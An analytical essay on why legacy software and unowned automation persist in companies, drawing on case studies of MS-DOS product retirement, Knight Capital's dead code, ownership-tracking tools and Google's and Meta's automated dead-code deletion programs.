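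Mehrizi and colleagues studied four companies that sold office software for MS-DOS, Microsoft's early text-based operating system, and had to replace those products with ones for Windows. In 2008 and 2009 the researchers held 49 interviews with managers, engineers, clients and industry figures, and compared the answers with company documents. The changeovers began between 1993 and 1995, so interviewees were often recalling events from more than a decade earlier.

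The researchers used five "self-reinforcing mechanisms" from earlier work to explain what keeps an old system in use. People who use a system every day stop noticing its details, which makes it easier to keep using (indwelling). The more colleagues accept a system as the proper one, the more others accept it too (legitimization). People who know a system well get more out of it (learning). Staff, tools and money that fit the system make it more valuable, which encourages the company to add more of them (resource complementarity). And when everyone uses the same system, continuing as before is the easiest way to coordinate (routinization).

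None of these mechanisms requires anyone to shift a burden onto someone else. Few of them keep the weekly report going after the analyst leaves, because nobody is learning more about it or buying tools to go with it.

Mehrizi and colleagues divide retirement into four phases. In realization, people examine the old system critically but keep using it. In reversion, they develop it further to meet new demands. In handover, they build ways to move its data and functions to the replacement. In marginalization, they gradually stop developing and using it. Companies often returned to an earlier phase, and the smallest company mostly needed only realization and marginalization.

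| Company (invented name) | Clients | MS-DOS products | Years to retire them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallCo | about 10 | 1 | 3 |
| MedCo | about 50 | 1 main product | 8 |
| LargStrict | more than 200 | 10 core, 45 customized | 11 |
| LargLenient | about 700 | 18 | more than 13 |

At SmallCo, the chief executive and the engineers decided in 1993 that MS-DOS had no future. When the developers reviewed their product, they found they had stopped noticing some of its basic assumptions, such as how it stored data. Convincing the financial officer, a major shareholder, took more than a year because the old product worked and clients were still asking for it.

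They settled the matter in 1994 by splitting the business. The financial officer took the license and the maintenance contracts to a new company, along with a senior developer and two support staff. The person who most wanted to keep the old product thus became responsible for maintaining it, which is roughly the remedy that follows from the incentive explanation. SmallCo's programmers still had to return to the old code every two or three months to handle a major support request.

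SmallCo also avoided transferring data from the old system. It built the new product from scratch, and somebody had to retype whatever old data the clients still needed. If the clients did the retyping, SmallCo was able to retire the old system so quickly partly because they did some of the work.

### Strengthening a system in order to drop it

The larger companies had to improve their old systems before they could retire them. At MedCo, newly hired developers soon dismissed MS-DOS as obsolete, but the Windows product wasn't ready until 2001 and clients were still paying for the MS-DOS product. Managers spent about three years defending the old product to their own staff. The marketing manager recalled having to step on a senior engineer's toes under the table when the engineer began listing the limitations of MS-DOS in front of a client at a sales demonstration.

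MedCo's engineers also had to learn more about MS-DOS, because clients were buying laser printers that the old operating system had no built-in way to run. The engineers studied the system's signals more closely than they ever had. In the researchers' terms, the company temporarily strengthened legitimization and learning, because abandoning the old product too soon would have broken its commitments to clients.

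The new hires and the veterans at MedCo both had personal reasons for their views. The new hires found Windows more fun, while almost everything the veterans knew was about to lose its value. The company eventually helped the veterans find jobs elsewhere. The model of the analyst and the 20 recipients predicts that people will remove too little, but the new hires would have removed the product too early, and clients would have borne much of the damage.

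LargStrict had a harder technical problem because its products used each other's data. Building the replacements took seven years, three more than planned, and the production manager compared it to replicating "the same old monster". The company had to repeat every update to an old product in its successor, so it refused many major changes during the last two years. Its engineers then spent nearly another year learning still more about MS-DOS to write converters for the clients' data. The converters weakened resource complementarity, since clients who could take their data with them had less reason to stay on the old products. In 2002 LargStrict set a strict deadline for clients to move and encouraged its MS-DOS specialists to found their own companies, which took over the support requests.

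LargLenient accepted almost every client request, even for Windows features in MS-DOS products. It eventually had one team on the old products, another on the new ones and a third on "gateways", programs that carried data between them. The gateways could have kept the old system in use, so the company gave them removal dates and made them mainly one-way. It sent only senior engineers to repair the old products, because the head of support feared that junior ones "may go there and never come back". Its formal support obligations ended in 2005, but occasional repairs continued.

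Mehrizi and colleagues argue that a company with many commitments and interconnected products has to strengthen some mechanisms for a time before it can end the others. Their four cases can't establish that this is necessary, because none of the companies with many clients tried to do without it. Comparing the two large companies suggests that some of the strengthening was optional. LargStrict refused major changes and finished at least two years before LargLenient, which accepted them. But LargStrict also had more power over its clients, so LargLenient might have lost business by copying it. Company size alone doesn't explain the delays, since LargStrict had about twice as many employees as LargLenient in 2009.

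For most of those years, the rival explanation fits these companies better than the incentive explanation. The old products earned money, clients depended on them, and the replacements didn't work yet. Managers knew this and assigned people to deal with it.

The finding about learning does apply to the weekly report. The sensible first step toward removing the script may be to write the documentation the analyst skipped, though a manager could easily see that as a waste of time on something the company is about to delete.

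All four companies were selling the software, so their experience may differ from that of organizations that only use it. *Breaking or keeping the habits* compares two such users, a large mortgage firm and an international telecommunications company. It finds that old habits kept people attached to the system they were supposed to leave, but also helped with the transition to its replacement. This is consistent with the broader point that a retirement plan shouldn't try to remove everything that sustains the old system at the same time.

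### Stuck with both systems

Some organizations install a new system but never manage to remove the old one. *Caught in between* (Rinta-Kahila, 2018) describes an organization that became a "prisoner" of its legacy system in this way. Rinta-Kahila's dissertation, *Pulling the plug* (2018), includes the case and calls the removal "insurmountable".

A factory can get into this position when its parent company introduces the same off-the-shelf software everywhere. Suppose the new package can't schedule one factory's machines, and replacing the factory's old scheduling program would take 400 hours. Somebody at the factory instead spends 30 hours writing a script that copies orders from the new package into the old program every night. (These numbers are invented.)

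Head office now sees the factory using the package, so it marks the site as finished and sends its specialists to the next one. When the package falls short again, nobody is left to fix it, and the factory writes another script. Each script adds 40 hours to the eventual replacement, because somebody will have to understand and undo it. After five scripts, the factory has spent 150 hours writing them, and replacing the old program would take 600. A sixth script would still take only 30 hours, so the shortcut looks even more attractive than it did the first time.

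Everyone in this loop acts reasonably given what they have to pay for. Head office saves money by standardizing and leaves the factory to deal with the gaps. The factory's scripts then make head office's next upgrade harder. An investigator who arrived after the fifth script would find an old program that is difficult and risky to remove, and might conclude that incentives had nothing to do with it. But both explanations can be true, because leaving the factory to cover the costs one year can make the program technically harder to remove the next. Head office could interrupt the loop by keeping its specialists at the factory until the old program is gone, so that the project that created the gaps also pays to close them.

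In other cases, changing internal budgets would not be enough. Rannisto, Penttinen and Rinta-Kahila (2025), in *Stuck in the middle*, studied an organization that introduced a new business-intelligence system, which turns company data into reports, but failed to discontinue the old one. They point to the organization's lack of control over external systems, which they link to off-the-shelf software. A company that writes its own software can change both ends of a connection, but one that buys it may have to wait for a supplier who gains nothing from the old system's removal. The supplier's decisions also impose an external cost, which the company's managers can't correct by moving money between departments.

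### Skills that fade while the software works

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* describes an IT services firm that stopped using a program that managed its fixed assets, meaning long-lived property such as equipment. The program had seemed to work well, but while it ran, the firm's accountants gradually lost the skill to do this work themselves. The loss became apparent only after the program was gone. The accountants' daily work suffered, and they and the firm had to find ways to recover.

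*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) explains such losses as a loop. As people rely more on automation, they and their organization become more complacent. They pay less attention to what the automation is doing, to maintaining their skills and to checking results. Their skills then fade, sometimes without workers or managers noticing.

A map of code or data would not reveal this dependency. It also affects whether waiting is safer. In the earlier example, the weekly report had a fixed chance of causing a failure that would take 200 hours to repair. If nobody remembers how to add up the sales figures by hand, the same failure might take 300 hours. Putting off removal to be safe may therefore make it more dangerous. However, the accounting case shows that switching off useful automation can also burden others, since managers made the decision and the accountants had to cope with it.

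Mirispelakotuwa, Syed and Wynn (2024) examined a similar loss in clerical work in *Is RPA-Related Process Knowledge Loss Real?* Robotic process automation (RPA) uses software bots that operate other programs through their ordinary screens, much as a clerk would. They studied an apparel manufacturer where bots had taken over repetitive tasks, and they distinguish three kinds of knowledge that can disappear. Coordination knowledge concerns the order of the steps. For example, a clerk who pays invoices might know that approval comes before payment. Contextual knowledge concerns outside circumstances that affect the work, and the clerk might know that one supplier always bills late in December. Experiential knowledge comes from practice, and might include what to do when an invoice lists the wrong currency.

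A company can lose its knowledge of a process even if its clerks stay. Mirispelakotuwa explains in *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss* that people retain this knowledge largely by doing the work. When a company divides a process between clerks and bots, each clerk sees less of it. Staff turnover, transfers to other jobs, outsourcing, weak oversight of the bots and people who keep what they know to themselves can add to the loss. Mirispelakotuwa cites Oshri and Plugge's research at a bank, where employees who no longer understood the automated tasks struggled to correct errors when a bot failed.

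Companies sometimes intend for staff to lose knowledge of the procedures that bots perform. Mirispelakotuwa's model associates intentional loss with connecting the bots to business process management, the organized design and oversight of a company's procedures. Presumably a company that has deliberately redesigned a procedure can decide that clerks no longer need to know every step. The model associates all the other causes with unintentional loss. In earlier interviews with RPA experts, Mirispelakotuwa and colleagues also found that companies using bots keep some of the knowledge.

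These findings identify possible causes but do not measure how much knowledge companies lose or how often. The model is based on a review of earlier research, expert interviews and an exploratory case study, and work on further cases was still under way in 2025. The model also does not establish who should have prevented the loss. The incentive explanation applies if one department gets the savings from a bot and another has to rebuild the process after a failure. A department that gets the savings and also has to rebuild the process may simply have failed to foresee the problem.

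### Knight Capital's leftover code

People often cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost a huge sum in 45 minutes, as an example of the danger of old code. At the time, it handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

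Knight's order router broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a running count of shares traded to detect when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If the function were switched on again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

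In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened on August 1, the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. In response to 212 customer orders of the affected kind, the router sent millions of orders, which led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

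The deployment error explains why this happened on August 1, 2012. If the technician had updated all eight servers, the flag would have started the new code on all of them. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, it named two critical technical missteps, the faulty deployment and the 2005 code move. It also noted that Knight had left the unused function in the router.

Because Knight had left Power Peg on its servers, failing to update one of them started a runaway trading program. Without Power Peg, the eighth server might still have mishandled the new orders, but the flag could not have started the old function. Leaving Power Peg in place also made it dangerous to roll back the update. While looking for the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Rolling back is normally cautious, but the previous version still contained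 Power Peg, so more orders began to set it off.

The old code and the bad deployment only partly explain the size of the loss. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no automatic limit that would have stopped trading once the firm's total exposure grew too large. A new flag, a test in 2005 or a second person checking the servers would probably also have prevented the disaster, even with Power Peg still in place.

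Power Peg was dead code inside a system that Knight's technology staff ran and updated, so it wasn't unowned in the way the weekly report was. A closer match is the 97 automated emails that an internal system sent to a group of employees before the market opened that morning. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Because they went to a group, reading them may not have been any one person's job. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived.

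The Knight case gives little support to the claim that old code persists because its costs fall on people other than those who could remove it. The SEC doesn't explain why Knight kept the Power Peg code in 2003. The programmers may have left the work to their successors or judged that deleting the code wasn't worth the risk. Knight bore most of the eventual loss itself and also paid a $12 million penalty. Its trades also moved share prices, which gave other investors better or worse deals than they would otherwise have had.

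Knight's disaster occurred while the company was finally trying to delete Power Peg. It removed the code from only seven of eight servers and reused a flag, which together did more harm than the previous nine years of neglect.

### The cases that researchers never see

Knight became famous because its failure was so severe. If deleting and testing a piece of code like Power Peg costs $10,000, doing so to avoid a $460 million loss is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 1 in 46,000. We can't tell from this case whether the chance for a typical piece of dead code is higher or lower, because nobody investigates leftover functions that sit on servers for nine years without causing harm. A company that deleted all of these functions would also make some mistakes in the process.

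Researchers tend to choose troubled organizations because a system that an engineer removes in an afternoon gives them little to study. *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance* found only 55 studies on the subject from 1991 to 2017, and these cover several ways of giving up a system, including people rejecting, quitting or replacing one. The published cases therefore can't show how often retirement fails. They probably also make retirement look more technically difficult than it usually is, because systems with many connections lead to the longest struggles.

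The study of the four software companies has a different selection problem. All four had completed the move to Windows and were still in business when the researchers studied them. The study would not include a company that dropped MS-DOS early, whether it went bankrupt or prospered. We would need both kinds of company to know whether MedCo's managers were right to defend the old product for so long.

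These companies were often right to be cautious, as Furneaux and Wade's work on the risks of replacement would suggest. The organization in Rannisto and colleagues' study faced obstacles outside its control. The evidence for misplaced costs is weaker and consists mainly of hints, such as SmallCo's split, which ended a year of argument by giving the old product to the person who wanted it. But the retirement projects all began with managers who wanted to get rid of a system and had some power to act, while the incentive explanation is mainly about automation that has no such manager. Case studies are likely to miss that kind of automation, because a company that has forgotten its weekly report has no retirement project to study and no reason to invite a researcher.

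## Company records of how automation loses its owner

Even forgotten scripts leave traces in staff directories, ownership registers and account settings. These records show how automation passes from one employee to the next and what happens to it when nobody takes it over.

### Spreadsheets that change hands

For *Supporting Professional Spreadsheet Users by Generating Leveled Dataflow Diagrams*, Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2010) interviewed 27 analysts at Robeco, a Dutch asset management company with about 1,600 employees. On average, each of the analysts' spreadsheets lasted more than five years and was used by 13 analysts. About half the tasks they described were calculations to support decisions, such as which shares to drop from a portfolio.

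The researchers hadn't planned to study handovers, but they started asking about them after the first interviewees kept bringing them up. Among the analysts, 85% said they often passed spreadsheets to colleagues, for instance because somebody was leaving, and 70% had struggled to understand one they received.

Hermans and colleagues then watched nine real handovers in which participants used a tool that diagrams how data moves through a spreadsheet. In all three handovers between colleagues, the person who knew the spreadsheet best had called it fairly simple, but was surprised by the diagram and asked more than once where some of the data came from. One of the files combined data from several sources for weekly reports and contained 7,215 formulas. A company may therefore lose some of an employee's knowledge before the employee leaves.

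These averages probably describe the spreadsheets that analysts thought worth mentioning, since nobody sampled files from the company's drives. We also can't tell from the figure of 13 users how many people were ever in charge of a file. A spreadsheet with 13 users is probably worth keeping, so the study supports the rival explanation at least as well as the incentive one. But it suggests that a file can easily outlast its author's time in the job, even when everyone involved behaves sensibly.

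### Ten thousand new owners at Facebook

A company can also keep a register of owners and try to correct it as people move, as Facebook does with a system called Ownesty. Ahlgren and colleagues list four main types of owner in the system: an individual, a team under a director, a smaller team under a manager, and an on-call rotation, whose members take turns responding to problems. Individuals and on-call rotations matter most in practice. A rotation survives the departure of any one member. It also puts a particular person on duty, and the group that received Knight Capital's 97 warning emails may have had no such person.

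The Ownesty system searches Facebook's logs for people who have worked with a file, table or other asset. It learns from earlier cases in which employees accepted or rejected a suggested owner, and often narrows the search to between 3 and 100 plausible candidates. It mainly uses decision trees, which are simple enough for employees to see why it suggested an owner. Because it relies on activity, it presumably does worst with automation that nobody touches, such as a weekly report that can run for years without an edit. Ahlgren and colleagues acknowledge that the most suitable owner may have just left.

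Facebook had about 100,000 scheduled data pipelines of one important type and recorded about 10,000 changes of owner among them in four months. If no pipeline changed hands twice, one in ten got a new owner. On several days, hundreds changed owner at once because of concentrated efforts to improve the records. Many of the changes may have corrected entries that had been wrong for much longer than four months, so the total doesn't measure how often responsibility moved during that period.

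Ahlgren and colleagues also write that companies typically have standard processes to rule out unowned assets, such as escalating the question to somebody more senior. This describes normal practice and isn't a count of assets, but it is evidence that not all organizations neglect the problem. Facebook treated a missing owner as a fault and built a system, Ownesty, to find better owners. Escalation can make sure that every asset has a recorded owner, but Facebook needed Ownesty because those records didn't stay correct.

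### Tracing people through their work

*Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) examined a much smaller organization. Its staff directory listed 73 people, but one of its Amazon Web Services accounts held 59,309 resources of types that should have an owner, or about 800 per person. These included databases, network gateways and small programs. Amazon's customers can tag each resource with an owner, but this organization didn't use the standard owner tags.

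Gilat and colleagues, who work for Sola Security, tested a system they designed themselves. It uses AI agents to search the records that employees leave as they work, such as tickets, code changes and the cloud provider's activity log. For example, a resource might carry a label that matches a software project. The project's history shows who changed the code, and the staff directory shows whether that person still works at the company.

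The researchers sorted each person's relation to a resource into five grades and gave each grade a weight:

| Relation to the resource | Usual weight |
|---|---|
| Explicit owner: the person's name is on it, or records show that they created it | 1 |
| Direct work: builds, changes, runs or answers for it | 1 |
| Indirect work: does the same for something around it | 0.5 |
| Relies on it | 0.25 |
| Peripheral: a weak link, such as a mention | 0.1 |

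Weighted recall is the total weight of the people a system found, divided by the total weight of everyone with a confirmed link. Suppose that, after the analyst has left, records connect three current employees to the weekly report. A technician once repaired it (weight 1), an administrator runs the server (0.5), and the manager with the budget spreadsheet once complained about a wrong total (0.25). A system that finds only the technician scores 1/1.75, or 57%. A system that finds both the technician and the administrator scores 1.5/1.75, or 86%.

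On 100 resources, Sola's system reached a weighted recall of 92.1%. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent running on the same AI model, reached 54.8%. The two found almost the same number of explicit owners, 47 and 48 out of 49. Sola's system did better overall because it found 131 of the 141 people who did direct work, while Claude Code found 53.

Some of that gap may come from what the researchers told each system to look for. Claude Code received no definition of ownership and wasn't told that its score depended on finding everybody who worked on a resource. The AI model that both systems ran on also judged the evidence, and the researchers didn't measure how often human judges would have agreed with it. The recall figures leave out people whom neither system found, so the true recall of both may be lower. The test covered only one organization.

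For 99 of the 100 resources, Sola's system found at least one current employee with a confirmed link. The researchers chose two resources from each of 50 types, so the sample isn't typical of the whole account. A confirmed link also doesn't mean that the employee has taken responsibility for the resource. The technician who once repaired the weekly report might not consider it theirs.

The weights suit a security team that needs somebody to fix a fault. Before retiring a resource, a company would care more about the people who rely on it, and Sola's system seems less good at finding them. It found 20 of the 40 people in the three weaker grades combined, while Claude Code found 29. For the weekly report, Sola's system might lead an engineer to the technician but not to the manager whose budget would break.

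Attribution is cheap, though, at $0.63 per resource. Covering all 59,309 resources would cost about $37,000, plus the initial work of learning the organization's habits. If prices are similar elsewhere, not knowing whom to ask is a weaker reason to leave old automation alone.

Gilat and colleagues never count a software account as an owner. If a deployment program created a database, their system traces that program's run back to a code change or ticket and considers the people named there as possible owners. It also excludes people who have left the company. If software accounts counted, automation could appear to have an owner forever, because those accounts don't leave when employees do.

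### What happens when nobody acts

Microsoft allows software accounts to own workflows in Power Automate, which it calls flows. If the owner is a person who leaves, the service slows the flow down, notifies all its owners and turns it off after 14 days if nobody acts, according to Microsoft's *Power Automate licensing FAQ*. The notice is of little use if the person who left was the only owner. Microsoft's *When premium flows are subject to license enforcement* gives a longer timetable for flows that require a paid license. Administrators have 90 days to act, and Microsoft may suspend the flow only after 180 days. An administrator who read both pages could reasonably expect to have anywhere from two weeks to six months before a flow stops.

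The flow eventually stops by default, but Microsoft's advice is mostly about how to keep it running. A company can transfer the flow to somebody else. It can also buy the flow its own license, which the FAQ prices at $150 a month, and put off choosing a new owner. That payment at least shows up as a cost in somebody's budget, much as a chargeback would. Microsoft's separate instructions for orphaned flows explain how administrators can add a co-owner, and describe this as a way to keep the business running. They don't include a step for checking whether anyone still needs the flow.

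Administrators have since gained an easier way to stop an unowned flow. azurecurve's *New Functionality In Microsoft Power Automate 2023 Wave 2* (2023) describes a page that shows a flow's last owner and the number of days since it last ran. Administrators can use the page to stop flows or to reassign them in bulk, where previously they had to reassign them one at a time. The weekly report would not have looked inactive there, because it would never have gone more than seven days without running.

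The same problem limits Power Automate's rule for inactive flows. *Can anyone tell me what's the limitation*, a thread on Microsoft's user forum, explains that flows on free, trial, community and Microsoft 365 plans turn off if nothing triggers them for 90 days, though users can turn them back on. iTeach MSU's *Auto shut-off of flows* (2024) passes on a workaround, which is to create a second flow that turns the others off and on again every 30 days. This would protect a flow that somebody needs once a year, but it would also protect useless ones, and the second flow would need an owner too.

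GitHub comes closer to a true expiry rule. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, it disables scheduled workflows in a public repository (a project anyone can view) after 60 days without activity there, to prevent unnecessary runs. Because the rule depends on project activity, a schedule alone isn't meant to keep a neglected job running.

Lack of activity is only a rough sign of neglect, because finished software may need no changes for months. *PSA*, a notice on the forum of the Julia programming language, warned that GitHub's rule could switch off CompatHelper, a scheduled job that proposes changes to a project's code. Maintainers had to turn it back on by hand to keep receiving its proposals. An inactive project may have little other upkeep, so the rule can switch off the automation that was maintaining it.

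GitHub, by contrast, keeps running a person's scheduled workflows by default after they are removed from an organization, as long as their GitHub account is still active. An employee may well keep a personal account after changing jobs. Notifications go to whoever last edited the schedule. If the analyst had set up the weekly report this way, it could keep running under their name after they left, and notices of its failures would go to them. GitHub does stop such jobs if the company manages its employees' accounts centrally and has shut the account down.

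The platform with the firmer expiry rule also lets a departed employee's jobs keep running. The expiry rule doesn't cover private repositories, where a company would normally keep a report on its own sales. For internal automation, Microsoft's license check is more likely to force somebody to make a decision, even though Microsoft designed it to collect payment.

### When the new owner doesn't know

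Microsoft recently had to decide who should answer for AI agents that have their own accounts in a company's systems. Each account must have a sponsor, who decides whether to renew, extend or remove the agent. A separate owner handles technical administration and can be another piece of software. If the sponsor leaves the company, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, so that a human is always accountable.

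But Microsoft also warns that the manager isn't told unless the company has set up notifications. The agent keeps running with all its permissions. The result is the same as when the analyst's former manager accepted the script and forgot it, except that this manager never had to accept the agent.

Microsoft's warning describes how the product works but doesn't include data on how often this happens. The company offers tasks that email managers and cosponsors about a change, which would keep them informed if they read the emails. Entra Diff, an unofficial tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, also lists new policies that can require sponsors to reconfirm an agent periodically. This gives sponsors a regular chance to remove the agent, though they can still renew it without thinking.

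Facebook's process requires more of people, because they can reject a suggested asset, delegate the decision or escalate it. They also have a reason to refuse, since a new owner may inherit the upkeep and any blame for a failure. Someone who accepts anyway has probably taken on some responsibility. Ahlgren and colleagues don't report how often people refused.

Naming an owner therefore changes only the record unless that person knows about it and has the authority to switch the automation off. Even then, the owner may have little incentive to do so. An owner who is woken at night whenever a pipeline fails has a good reason to repair or retire it. But the new owner of the weekly report loses nothing while it runs smoothly, even though it wastes six minutes of 20 other people's time.

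Researchers could have used Facebook's 10,000 changes of owner to study why unowned pipelines persist. They could have compared pipelines that got new owners with similar ones that still listed an outdated owner, and counted how many of each the company had retired a year later. More retirements in the first group would suggest that pipelines had persisted because they lacked a responsible owner. If the new owners had reviewed their pipelines and kept nearly all of them, that would be good evidence that the pipelines were worth keeping.

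## Large-scale deletion of unused code and what it shows about causes

Several software companies have gone beyond naming owners and funded central teams that find unused code and either delete it or write the deletion for an engineer to approve. If old automation persists because the people who would have to remove it gain little from doing so, these teams should find plenty to delete, and few people should want it back. If most old automation is worth keeping, engineers should reject many of the deletions.

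Like Google's removal teams, these programs both reduce the work of removal and shift it to a central group, so their results don't cleanly separate the two effects. They also mostly target dead code and stale flags rather than unowned automation. Even so, they are the largest record of what happens when somebody else does most of the removal work.

### Flags that outlast their features

Programmers usually intend feature flags to be temporary, and a project's version history records when each one was added and removed. In *Capture the Feature Flag* (2020), Meinicke, Hoyos and colleagues used these histories to follow 7,593 flags in 100 open-source projects. They estimated lifetimes with Kaplan-Meier survival analysis, which also uses data from flags that are still in the code. A three-year-old flag that nobody has removed counts as having lasted at least three years.

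Meinicke and colleagues estimated that half of all flags disappear within 15 months, but that about a quarter last more than eight years. That quarter may include flags that have become permanent settings people still use, and the researchers point out that an outsider can't always tell these from forgotten ones. The browser project Chromium supplied 1,790 of the flags, nearly a quarter of the total, so its practices may weigh heavily in the estimate.

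Flags removed by the person who added them had lasted 189 days less, on average, than flags removed by somebody else. This difference may not mean that owners retire things sooner. The longer a flag lasts, the more likely it is that the person who added it has moved on, so a long life could be the cause of removal by somebody else rather than the result. The comparison also leaves out flags that nobody had removed.

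*Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) examines Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and GitLab, a platform for developing software. Both projects have rules that flags should be removed once a feature is stable. Half of the flags in Kubernetes last at least 734 days, compared with 185 days in GitLab. Kubernetes releases a new version every three or four months and GitLab every month, so a typical flag in either project lasts roughly six to eight releases.

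By August 2025, programmers had removed 3,038 of the 3,442 flags ever added to GitLab, or 88%. For Kubernetes, the count was 448 of 603, or 74%, but about 200 of those additions and removals were existing flags that programmers had only reformatted or alphabetized. Without them, the share is about 60%.

The number of flags in Kubernetes rose from 70 in March 2019 to 155 in July 2025. GitLab had 335 by the end of 2020, largely because a migration brought in 222 at once. By August 2025 it had 403, a net gain of only about 15 a year, even though it had added hundreds. This suggests that removals can nearly keep pace with additions when they are part of the release routine. Still, Tërnava found eight flags in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab that had already lasted longer than any flag the project had removed.

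### Servers doing no work

*New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’* (Koomey and Taylor, 2015) found that 30% of nearly 4,000 servers at North American companies had done no useful computing in six months or more. *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) used a larger sample and put the figure at about 25% for companies that had not yet tried to remove such servers. About 30% of virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one) were also doing nothing. These counts leave out machines whose work benefits nobody, such as a server that only sends an unread report.

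Four of the five facilities in the first sample let the researchers look again a year later. Their share of comatose servers had fallen from 34% to 8%, which Koomey and Taylor attribute to managers seeing how much money they were wasting. The information didn't change who paid for the electricity, but it saved managers the work of finding the machines. Ignorance therefore seems to explain much of the waste at these sites, and it might also explain why a department head never cancels the weekly report. Once managers knew about the machines, they evidently didn't think most of them were worth keeping, which counts against the rival explanation.

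*The Case of the Zombie Servers*, from the American environmental group NRDC, says idle servers stay on because no one knows they are unused or no one wants to risk switching them off. If managers did switch off most of theirs within a year, fear was probably a smaller obstacle than not knowing which servers were idle. But all the data came from customers of TSO Logic, a company that sells software for finding such waste, so these managers may have been unusually keen to cut it. There was also no comparison group, and some facilities added new servers, which lowers the percentage that are idle even if nobody switches off an old one.

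### How Google finds dead code

Google's deletion program, Sensenmann (German for "the Grim Reaper"), began at a hackathon in Zürich. Norman explains that Sensenmann uses the log entries that internal programs write when they run.

Suppose one program ran this morning and another last ran more than a year ago. Google's build system records which libraries each program uses, so Sensenmann can mark the first program and all of its libraries as alive. It keeps any library the two programs share and proposes deleting the old program along with any libraries that only it uses.

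Google's testing system keeps running the tests for libraries that nothing else uses. If those runs counted as use, no library with tests would ever appear unused. Sensenmann therefore keeps or deletes a library and its tests together. When it isn't clear which library a test belongs to, Sensenmann picks the one with the most similar name.

An engineer then reviews the proposed deletion. Engineers can put code on a blocklist, for instance because a program runs somewhere it can't send log entries from, or because it exists only as an example for others to copy. In 2023, Sensenmann was submitting more than 1,000 deletions a week and had removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code.

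Norman reports that feedback was more often negative than positive, and that some engineers were unhappy to receive automated proposals to delete code they had written. People have little reason to write in about a deletion they agree with, so the negative feedback doesn't show that the code was useful. The team responded partly by explaining each proposal more clearly and reassuring engineers that they could reverse a deletion.

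Google estimates that the program has saved tens of times its cost in maintenance. If that is roughly right, Google was better off without code that its engineers had left in place. The incentive explanation fits this well, because deleting a dead library takes its owner's time, while much of the saving goes to the testing system and to engineers who update code across the company. But deleting the code by hand might not have been worthwhile for Google either. If an engineer has to spend an hour to save the company half an hour, it makes sense to leave the code alone until a machine can do most of the work. Norman doesn't say how many proposals engineers rejected or how much dead code remained, so we can't tell how much the total amount of dead code fell, even though the program deleted a lot of it.

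### How Meta deletes code and data

Meta's equivalent is SCARF, the Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework. Every day it combines a map of references with usage records, such as whether a web address has received any requests, to find code that nothing in use refers to. Because some programs call code by spelling out its name, SCARF also searches for the name as plain text before deleting anything. It then writes a change for an engineer to review. In a few programming languages, Meta trusts the analysis enough to make the change without review. Some mistaken deletions have reached the live product.

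An earlier version of SCARF checked each piece of code separately for references to it, so it could miss two dead functions that referred to each other. Analyzing the whole map of references at once increased the amount of dead code removed from one of Meta's largest codebases by nearly 50%. This increase didn't require any new reason to delete code, so some apparent reluctance may just be difficulty finding dead code.

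SCARF goes further with stored data. It measures how often programs read each type of data and checks whether any code refers to it. If it finds no use, it opens a ticket telling the responsible team that it will remove the data. After a set period, even without a reply, it blocks all access, like the trial shutdowns of servers at Microsoft, and if no problem appears, it deletes the data. In one year, it removed 12.8 million types of data from 21 storage systems.

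Silence therefore leads to removal, whereas most automation stays in place when nobody says anything. According to Meta, engineers often point out unused data that SCARF has wrongly kept, but rarely point out data in use that it has wrongly marked for removal. This is the closest these accounts come to recording how often people want something back, and it suggests that they seldom do. But SCARF selects only data with no sign of use, so we would expect few complaints even if the rival explanation were correct.

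Meta has published two conflicting accounts of how fast it deletes code. Meta says on its engineering blog that SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines over five years, in over 370,000 changes according to a companion post. The abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (Shackleton, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, 2023) gives 104 million lines "in the last year alone". These could both be true only if nearly all the deletions came in the final year. Both accounts also say that SCARF deleted 12.8 million types of data in one year, so the abstract's one-year period for the code may be a mistake carried over from that figure. If the five-year figure is right, SCARF deleted about 20 million lines a year, with roughly 270 lines per change.

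People still have to decide when a product should end. At Meta, an engineer judges whether one request a day to a discontinued product's address is enough use to keep it. The company also mentions deletion as an option when it asks engineers to move their code off an old internal tool. This resembles the reminders in the Lego experiment, but Meta doesn't report how many engineers choose to delete.

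### Badges for deleting code

Sculley and colleagues wanted companies to reward deletion, and Meta does. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) describes a company-wide initiative called Better Engineering, which began in 2016. Meta's guideline is for teams to spend 20% to 30% of their engineering effort on it. Engineers also earn badges for their internal profiles, including one for deleting 100,000 or more lines of code.

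In the earlier model of the technician, a badge increases the credit for a successful removal. Meta also makes blame easier to assign, because it investigates every outage and records which code change, if any, caused it. This practice may stop engineers from deleting code carelessly to earn a badge, but it may also make cautious engineers leave old code in place.

About 14% of code changes at Meta had titles or tags that suggested code improvement, compared with 4% in an older study. Only 4.3% mentioned Better Engineering, the official program, so most improvement seems to happen outside it. The word "dead" appeared in 0.5% of changes, although other removals may have used different words. Mockus and colleagues didn't measure whether the badges made any difference. Engineers who tidy up without being asked may take pride in their work or expect to edit the same code again soon.

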